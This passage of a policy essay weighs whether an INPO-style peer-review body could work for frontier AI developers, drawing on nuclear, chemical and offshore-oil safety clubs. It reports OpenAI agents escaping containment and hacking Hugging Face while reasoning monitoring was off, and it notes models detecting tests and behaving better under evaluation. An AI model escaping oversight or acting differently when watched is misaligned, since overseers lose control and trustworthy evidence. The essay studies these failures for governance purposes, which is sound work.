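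OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to safety and security work, and required closer monitoring of its internal tests. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said the risks would need the whole industry's attention.

Many outsiders also treated it as an industry problem. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, saw deep flaws in frontier developers' security generally and in government oversight of them. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wanted mandatory rules for AI and said that Anthropic's models had escaped too (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026). In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging every frontier developer to join a shared agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification.

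The federal response was quieter. The White House first said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). It then worked with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The incident therefore brought demands on every developer, although OpenAI bore most of the visible consequences.

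### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

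The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. By one rough count, 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing, according to thezvi. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter played down the chance that AI could destroy civilisation.

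The letter is good evidence that many people at these companies know they depend on each other. It is weaker evidence that they learned this from the Hugging Face incident, because Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The utilities had set up their own inspectors. The AI employees who signed turned instead to government, partly because rival developers may not be able to agree lawfully on a slowdown, and they didn't mention peer review.

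### What rivals could see and do

No other developer could have foreseen the Hugging Face incident. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent going online without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI had also left its system for monitoring models' reasoning off for these tests. It later concluded that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A peer reviewer who asked in June which internal tests ran without monitoring might have found the gap.

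After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). He was arguing for openness and broad access to AI, whereas INPO keeps its reports confidential.

AI developers would also find it harder than nuclear utilities did to put pressure on each other. A utility executive who criticised another company's plant had little to gain from slowing that company down, but an AI executive could gain a lot from slowing a rival. Trout adds that many AI companies are start-ups losing money quickly, so their owners probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster.

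### When it pays to fund peer review

A developer that cares only about money should help fund peer review when s × L × d is greater than c. L is the industry's total loss from a serious accident at another developer, and s is the share of that loss this developer would bear. Peer review lowers the yearly probability of such an accident by d and costs the developer c each year.

Suppose an accident would cost the industry $50 billion and one developer would bear 20 per cent of that, or $10 billion. If peer review cut the probability of an accident from 3 per cent a year to 2 per cent, it would save that developer an average of $100 million a year. If the developer paid $40 million a year for peer review, its average net saving would be $60 million a year.

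This omits customers who might leave the company that had the accident. Those customers matter more to AI developers than to utilities with separate territories. The table shows how the result changes if the developer picks up some of its rival's business.

| Value of customers won from the rival | Developer's net loss from the accident | Yearly benefit of peer review | Result after paying $40 million |
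|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $100 million | $60 million gain |
| $7 billion | $3 billion | $30 million | $10 million loss |
| $12 billion | $2 billion gain | Minus $20 million | $60 million loss |

Peer review stops paying for itself once the developer expects to win more than $6 billion in business from its rival's accident. Above $10 billion, the developer would profit from the accident, so it would be better off if the rival stayed careless.

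But competitors don't always gain. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more value than Ford or Chrysler when either of those two recalled cars. Data on whether OpenAI's rivals won or lost customers after July 2026 would be useful.

Even when peer review is worth the money, each developer may prefer to let the others pay. If five developers in the position shown in the first row each contributed $40 million, together they would spend $200 million to save $500 million. But if one dropped out and the programme became a fifth less effective, that developer would save $40 million and lose $20 million in protection, so each would have a reason to leave. INPO keeps its members from leaving through pressure from other chief executives and from the insurer.

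The Price-Anderson Act strengthens the financial tie among American nuclear operators. Each operator must buy insurance against harm to the public from its own reactors. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must pay an extra premium for each of its reactors, up to a legal limit. For example, if claims exceeded the insurance by $4.5 billion and the scheme covered 90 reactors, operators would owe $50 million per reactor, even for reactors with perfect safety records.

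The law didn't produce peer review by itself. Congress added the shared premium in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. Yet officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The premium was then at most $5 million per reactor, which may have been too little to change how utilities behaved.

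Trout discusses a similar rule for AI, under which the industry would share the cost of a catastrophe that the responsible company couldn't pay for. In the table's second row, a developer that also owed $5 billion to the victims would lose a net $8 billion, so peer review would be worth $80 million a year to it, again more than it costs. Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough without something like an insurance mandate.

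### Whether the incident was AI's Three Mile Island

Sceptics can reasonably argue that it took an accident to create INPO. In 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, the utilities had the same plants and much the same shared liability, but they had not founded such an institute. The chemical industry likewise acted only after Bhopal. Even now, reactor companies that were not around for Three Mile Island are slow to sign up. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, although some of the others were considering it.

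The Hugging Face incident is a doubtful substitute for a founding accident. Hassabis published the proposal behind SAFA a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident can't have given the companies the idea, though it may have made them more willing to cooperate.

Other signs from September 2026 were discouraging. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, said the company was not alone in still having no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China wouldn't join it. Both statements appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

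It is still early, since INPO opened nine months after Three Mile Island and the same interval after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 ends in April 2027. The clearest evidence of a founding accident would be a developer letting a competitor's engineers examine its internal testing and then fixing what they found. Another sign would be Google or Anthropic changing its own practices and citing the incident as the reason. Researchers could also repeat Barnett and King's study with AI accidents before and after July 2026, though the effect would be hard to detect in a company as diversified as Google.

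Nuclear history offers only limited guidance here. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works, lists several differences between the fields, including the speed of AI development and the lack of a consensus about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. It concludes that the comparison can still supply warnings and widen the range of ideas considered, but that copying a nuclear institution directly requires a much closer match. As a warning about timing, it notes that governments seriously considered putting nuclear technology under international control between 1944 and 1951, but support faded as the Cold War set in.

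### Organising before a disaster

There is at least one good example of businesses that acted early. Barnett and King describe a 1996 study of hotel owners at Niagara Falls, who saw that development could spoil the scenery and formed an organisation to limit development. Nearby hotels were more likely to survive as a result. But the hotel owners could all see the threat, and they could deal with it without revealing trade secrets.

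Civil aviation is a closer comparison, although it had many accidents. In the 1950s there were 14 or 15 major ones a year, and only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly. Boeing worked with the regulator on safety because it needed more passengers. By 1991 there were only four or five major accidents a year, despite at least ten times as many flights. A run of smaller AI incidents could give developers a similar commercial reason to cooperate, especially if businesses became reluctant to use AI agents. However, Boeing worked with a public agency, and its competitors didn't inspect its factories.

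SAFA could become a better example than either if it adopts peer review, because its founders started planning it under the threat of government control, without waiting for a catastrophe.

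## What other industries show about when safety clubs work

A safety club is a voluntary body whose members promise to operate more safely than the law requires. INPO is usually cited as the success, though nobody has measured how much of the nuclear industry's improvement it caused. There is much better data on the chemical industry's club, which has a worse record. The offshore oil industry received official advice to copy INPO but set up a weaker body.

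### INPO's record

The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that the nuclear industry had greatly reduced its automatic emergency shutdowns over 30 years and cut its "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. The commission gave INPO part of the credit, in a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Plants also ran more of the time, and American reactors' output rose from less than 60 per cent of their maximum in 1980 to around 90 per cent by the early 2000s.

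These trends are consistent with INPO's account of itself, but operators had their own reasons to avoid shutdowns. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

The study people cite for INPO's effect is a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). It links a computer simulation of how information moves between INPO and the industry to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho, the results showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when its purpose was safety. Because these results depend on assumptions about how plants learn, the simulation can show how INPO might have improved plants but can't confirm that INPO did.

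There are no non-members to compare directly with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which hides its effect.

Any of several other changes after Three Mile Island could have produced some of the improvement. The NRC demanded better operator training, stricter licensing, more inspections, and new control-room instruments and cooling equipment. The utilities' mutual insurer also started up.

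Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices, and some officials feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that regulated utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of nationwide trends.

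The sold reactors did slightly better, if anything. They had fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because every shutdown cost them profits, while regulated utilities could pass more of their costs on to customers.

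Both groups of plants belonged to INPO, so membership can't explain the difference between them. The result is mildly encouraging for AI, because it shows that companies can pursue profit in a competitive market without becoming less safe. But Hausman thinks the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and warns that it might not hold for a plant about to shut for good. It also provides little direct evidence about catastrophes, which are too rare to measure.

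### Responsible Care and the problem of who joins

The chemical industry offers a better test because many companies stayed out of its safety club, Responsible Care. American manufacturers launched it in 1989, near the end of a decade in which the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Their trade association required its members to take part.

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association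 had never expelled a company for falling short.

Researchers evaluating the programme have to account for the fact that companies chose to join. The club may look harmful because companies with bad records joined to improve their image, or effective because companies that already planned to clean up joined knowing it would require little extra.

King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its workforce and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

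Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Measured against their branch of the industry, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Members were still getting cleaner, since the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

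To deal with self-selection, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. In that comparison, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

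Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, instead looked for an instrument, meaning something that makes a company more likely to join Responsible Care but has no other effect on the plant under study. For example, local rules might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme would then cost Dow less, making all its plants more likely to be in it, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey rules don't cover. If the Louisiana plant then polluted less, the programme would probably be the cause.

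They found instead that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, equivalent to losing about four years of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, which is debatable. Their earlier working paper, with a smaller sample, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but none of these analyses found that membership reduced pollution on average.

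### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership cut a plant's accidents by 69 per cent, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that already fell under strict air pollution rules. Companies with a high share had to clean up anyway, so the programme's pollution code added little to their costs, but the air rules had little to do with preventing explosions or falls.

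The raw figures look less promising. Slides on *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, show that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year. The benefit comes from the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. The data included only 304 accidents, and the result met only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was smaller, at 0.66 accidents.

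If the programme did prevent accidents but failed to reduce pollution, cost may be the reason. The slides suggest that executives can prevent many accidents by giving safety more attention, which saves their companies money on insurance and legal claims. Reducing pollution often means buying new equipment, without similar savings. An AI peer-review institute might likewise improve incident drills quickly, but make much slower progress on anything that takes computing power away from a new model.

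### Peer review, then outside certification

Responsible Care also tried a form of peer review. Starting in 1996, people from other chemical companies reviewed each member's management process at its headquarters and plants (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

They think it failed, based on a telephone test by the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation. In 1992 the group called 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to disclose. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine. When the group tried again in 1998, 25 per cent of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

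This is weak evidence about safety, since a plant that answers the telephone badly can still be good at preventing leaks. The reviews were a more serious problem. They didn't identify broken rules, so unlike INPO's reviews, they gave a company with poor practices few findings to respond to.

The association eventually required every member to hire an outside certifier from 2005 and to renew the certification every three years. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

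Later studies found no sign that certification helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Both studies accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

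| Study | Plants and years | How it handled the choice to join | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Compared each company with itself over time | No faster improvement in emissions |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Instruments, including pressures on a company's other plants | Pollution 15.9 per cent higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | An instrument based on air pollution rules; also matching | Accidents down 69 per cent, less with matching |
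| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Before-and-after comparison with instruments | Certification had no clear effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Before-and-after comparison, with checks for self-selection | Certification had no clear effect on accidents |

Certifiers checked how companies managed safety and pollution, but a company can record its emissions well without reducing them. Li and colleagues offer another explanation in the case of accidents, which is that plants already had good reasons to prevent them. In their 2014 paper, they also found no benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010. Either the programme helped only in its early years or the rest of the industry caught up.

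### Why members shirk

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat programmes like these as clubs in the economist's sense. Members share a good reputation that outsiders can't have, and one company's use of it doesn't leave less for the others. That reputation depends on what members do, but the public usually sees only who belongs. A member can therefore free-ride by skipping the required work while still benefiting from the club's reputation. If enough members do this, membership loses its value.

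Some free-riders never join. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that nonmembers can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes another problem, adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to join. King and Lenox found this pattern in Responsible Care.

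Potoski and Prakash describe three defences against shirking: outside audits, public disclosure of the findings, and sanctions by the club. They call a programme with audits alone a "weak sword", one that adds disclosure a "medium sword", and one with all three a "strong sword".

A member that cares only about money will do the safety work if its yearly cost, C, is less than p × L, where p is the chance of getting caught skipping it and L is the loss that follows. Suppose the work costs $10 million, an auditor would catch a company that skipped it one time in five, and expulsion would cost that company $15 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so the company skips the work. If the club also published the finding and the company lost another $40 million of business as a result, the expected loss would rise to $11 million and the company would do the work.

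Responsible Care began with no enforcement and added only weak enforcement in 2005, so its disappointing results fit the theory fairly well. But programs with weak enforcement sometimes work. Li and colleagues cite Potoski and Prakash's finding that plants improved their environmental performance after adopting ISO 14001, an international management standard with outside certification.

INPO fits the theory poorly because its members answer to other chief executives and the insurer rather than to the public. King and Lenox conclude that a club needs "informed outsiders" who can judge its members and penalise them, and note that INPO had twice shown its assessments to the NRC. For an AI institute, publishing every report may therefore matter less than making sure that someone with power over the developers reads each one.

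### What the oil industry built instead of an INPO

In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. That August, two INPO officials were due to attend a meeting of the presidential commission on the disaster. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any body like INPO for the oil industry would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

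The commission's final report recommended an industry safety institute similar to INPO (Safety+Health, *Government, industry unprepared for risks*). The other co-chairman, Bob Graham, said it was "an open question" whether oil executives would treat the spill the way the nuclear and chemical industries had treated their disasters (NEI Nuclear Notes, a nuclear trade group's blog, 2011).

The commission did not want the American Petroleum Institute (API) to run such a body. API wrote the industry's technical standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. *Changing Business as Usual* quotes an industry representative saying that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could easily reach. API had also spent years opposing a rule that would have made companies adopt a full safety management system. Between 2004 and 2009,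 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both places.

API created the Center for Offshore Safety anyway and put its own standards and certification arm in charge. API named INPO and Responsible Care among the Center's models but planned to rely on independent auditors, according to ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety*. The Center shared INPO's purpose but lacked its independence from lobbying and its teams of visiting peers.

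Five years later, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated the commission's advice. Its report, *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), suggested separating the Center from API and making every offshore company join. That would have been difficult in the Gulf, which had about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors with differing commercial interests.

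The Center's director replied that it had already carried out several of the recommendations and would "love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016). API still describes the Center as its own in *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS*, written as the Center entered its second decade.

A later committee was moderately positive about the Center. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) lists it among several changes that together made the industry safer, along with a new safety regulator, compulsory safety management systems and better equipment for capping wells, but nobody can separate the Center's contribution from the rest. The Center's own safety indicators were mixed, and the committee thought the industry's data were too immature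 to estimate the risk of another catastrophe. Some companies took safety culture seriously, but many had barely engaged with it.

The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with improving members' safety systems and spreading good practice, but finds large gaps in its data. Members accounted for 78 per cent of offshore activity in 2024, yet the Center's reports included only 3 of the 12 occupational deaths in federal data for 2020 to 2024. Most of the omissions the blog describes involved companies outside the Center, but one was a death in 2024 during work for a member. Several large drilling contractors haven't joined, including Transocean, which operated the Deepwater Horizon.

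Offshore oil is the closest comparison for using INPO's method in an industry of direct competitors, and even a disaster and a presidential commission weren't enough to make those companies try it. Frontier AI developers would have an easier task in one respect, because there are only a few of them. They could still repeat API's mistake if they put reviewers inside a body that lobbies for them.

### The conditions compared

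Three industries are too few to show which of the conditions below matters most, because they differ in many ways at once. The best-supported lesson is that a club needs consequences for poor performance, but even there the evidence comes mainly from comparing Responsible Care with INPO. The case for a small membership is mostly theoretical. In the table, E marks cells based on evidence and J marks cells based on judgment.

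| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | Center for Offshore Safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes, 22 (E) | No, about 130 to 160 companies in the 1990s (E) | No, if it covered the whole industry (E) | Yes, if only the leading developers join (J) |
| Shared harm | Strong after Three Mile Island (E) | Strong after Bhopal, judging by share prices (E) | Probably strong after the 2010 spill (J) | Partial, since a rival's accident could also bring new customers (J) |
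| Inspection | Staff and visiting peers watch the work (E) | Self-assessment, then limited peer review, then outside certifiers (E) | Outside auditors (E) | No peer review; SAFA reportedly plans to qualify auditors (E) |
| Expulsion | Possible and costly, though INPO had never used it by 2007 (E) | Possible, but never used for poor performance by 2000 (E) | Probably a weak threat, since major companies operate without joining (J) | Undecided in the reports on SAFA (E) |
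| Regulator behind the club | The NRC, which can close plants (E) | Agencies enforced the law but not the club's codes (J) | A federal regulator with direct power over operators but not contractors (E) | CAISI tests models, but no agency has the NRC's powers (E) |

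## Whether AI safety practice is settled enough to review

Economists could evaluate Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, because the industry had years of public data on pollution and accidents. AI developers have no such record, so peer reviewers would have to define good practice before there was evidence of which practices prevent harm.

### What a usable criterion needs

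A usable review criterion describes a practice that visiting reviewers can observe and that makes harm less likely when done well. People in the field must broadly agree on what doing it well or poorly looks like, and two competent reviewers who see the same evidence should give it similar ratings.

The criterion "Someone who can delay a release reads the final test results before the company sets a launch date" is much better than "Management takes safety seriously," which gives reviewers nothing definite to check. With the first, they can compare the dates and ask that person what the results showed.

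The link between a review criterion and harm is the hardest part to establish. Suppose six frontier developers each had a 3 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. The industry would have one about every five or six years, so even if a criterion halved the risk, confirming this from accidents alone would take decades. Reviewers would have to learn mainly from near misses, such as an AI agent going online without permission. AVERI's assurance levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked, not whether the things checked matter much for safety.

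Chance can also inflate agreement between reviewers. If two reviewers each passed 80 per cent of practices at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Reviewers with the same pass rates who agreed 84 per cent of the time would score only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

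### What reviewers could start from

The obvious material for a peer review is the safety frameworks in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

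A company that copied the best commitment any developer had made on each point would have scored 54 per cent. This ceiling is more useful here than the median because it indicates how much developers collectively know how to promise. The ceiling was 75 per cent for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risks. Reviewers would therefore have much fuller commitments to draw on for governance.

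These scores measure what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do. xAI, for example, had committed to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on them. Ratings also vary between assessors. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while AI Lab Watch, which counts more than written commitments, gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20 per cent. The team behind the 65 criteria discussed its scores until few disagreements remained, so its results don't show how often separate reviewers would have agreed.

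The frameworks have a similar basic structure. Most cover two to four dangers from a short list that includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and most require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also recommends industry-wide measures, organised by ability thresholds.

Developers agree much less about how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers usually set limits on what a model can do, which are a poor measure of how likely anyone is to get hurt. According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level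 of risk in other dangerous industries.

Many developers assess how much risk a model adds to what already exists, but they use different baselines. If each new model could be 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, ten releases could raise the risk by 63 per cent without any developer breaking its commitments. Ziosi and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports for guidance on better thresholds and as evidence that developers lack a shared baseline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) likewise found that organisations rank risks in different and sometimes incompatible ways.

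The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a common standard. Its safety chapter tells developers to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether the risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company (Future of Life Institute, 2025). For testing and risk modelling, the code requires the "state of the art". It defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, but doesn't explain how to decide which measures qualify. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, specific rules soon go out of date, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

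Eder, Oueslati and colleagues suggest how to fill that gap in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, an Oxford memo from April 2026. They propose that a safety measure should count as state of the art if it is technically feasible, its benefits justify the burden, and independent experts can check the claims made for it. They don't survey current practice. The Future Society, which co-published the memo, adds in a 2026 summary under the same title that the EU's AI Office should keep a register of the measures that qualify.

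On this view, a practice isn't state of the art just because developers accept it. Criteria written only by a peer-review institute's members would not meet that standard, so the institute would need outside researchers on its drafting committees.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), RAND's study of American security rules, also warns against leaving verification to the companies. It describes defence contractors who vouched for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample of them in 2019, some had not even set up multi-factor authentication.

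The RAND paper also describes a trade-off in how to write the rules. A prescriptive standard requires a site to build a fence, which any two auditors can confirm. An outcome-based standard requires the site to keep intruders away from dangerous chemicals. This makes more sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, but the auditor has to decide how much protection is enough. The criteria that reviewers would rate most consistently may therefore reveal the least about safety.

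### Four sample criteria

No published source contains the criteria below. They show how far current knowledge would take a reviewer on four subjects.

| Subject | Sample criterion | What reviewers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody can copy a frontier model's weights without a colleague's approval, and an outside team tries to steal them every year | Access lists, a live request for access, the team's report and the repairs that followed |
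| Incident reporting | Staff report any unauthorised action by a model within a day, and a named manager records the response | A sample of monitoring alerts, traced to the company's list of incidents |
| Dangerous capabilities | The developer tests the version it will release and compares the results with limits it set beforehand | Test records, the model's full output and the date of the limits |
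| Unintended goals | For each reason to believe that a model has no harmful goals of its own, the developer states what would count against it and looks for that in tests and real use | The written argument, monitoring results and any conclusions the developer later changed |

Weights are the learned numbers that store a model's abilities, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out ways to protect them and defines five levels of security. Basic protection is fairly settled. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting developers' research methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that the measures required at the lower levels closely match practices most frontier developers may already follow.

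Practice is less settled for stronger protection. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from the 2024 report with existing security standards and found no detailed standard for several important ones, including simulated theft of the weights. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on their own judgement for the second half of the sample criterion, although the first half rests on familiar practice. Detailed standards can also fail. Some of the automated scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes still received certificates.

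Incident reporting is easy to observe. If reviewers drew 20 genuine incidents from the monitoring alerts and found 12 on the company's incident list, they would know staff had recorded 60 per cent of the sample. The total number of reports would be a poor measure, because a developer that watches its models more closely will find more problems.

The Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in this test. OpenAI had not turned on its system for monitoring models' reasoning, so there would have been no alerts to sample. Reviewers would first have to ask which uses of a model went unmonitored. Internal use matters especially because companies run their most capable models for weeks before release, according to *Scaling Securely*, by the policy research group IAPS. IAPS has proposed a single standard for reporting the risks of internal use under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU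 code, which suggests that developers don't yet have one.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder to review. Peers could easily confirm that a developer tested the right version and set its limits in advance, but they might not agree on what the results meant. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the company's threshold for creating new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* describes continuing difficulty in telling when models cross such thresholds.

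Outside testers can even disagree about which model they are testing. When a safety filter flagged a prompt sent to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Testers using the API got a refusal instead, unless they chose to retry the prompt on Opus. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators handled this differently, so their scores for Fable 5 were not directly comparable.

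Evidence about unintended goals is the weakest. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In 2025 Anthropic withheld full results from a set of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. The company didn't trust the results to reflect real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

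Developers' conclusions can also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, put the alignment risk from Fable 5 at "very low". With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. A reviewer could check that a developer takes such evidence seriously, but nobody could yet write a criterion that reliably separates a model with harmful goals from one without them.

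### Why sceptics would wait

A test of AI models is saturated when the best models score so close together that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used tests and found high or very high saturation in 29. If a review criterion named a particular test, all developers might soon pass it, regardless of the differences between their models.

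Researchers can recover some of the lost information by studying how a model reaches its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only tasks that models had solved. An AI judge compared new models' work with that of earlier models, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the new models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one.

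The method was less reliable for new kinds of models. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which arrived in early 2025. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unexpected jumps in ability matter most.

In the same study, hiding the models' reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies often withhold that reasoning from outsiders, so a peer reviewer working inside the developer could learn much more from an old test than the public can.

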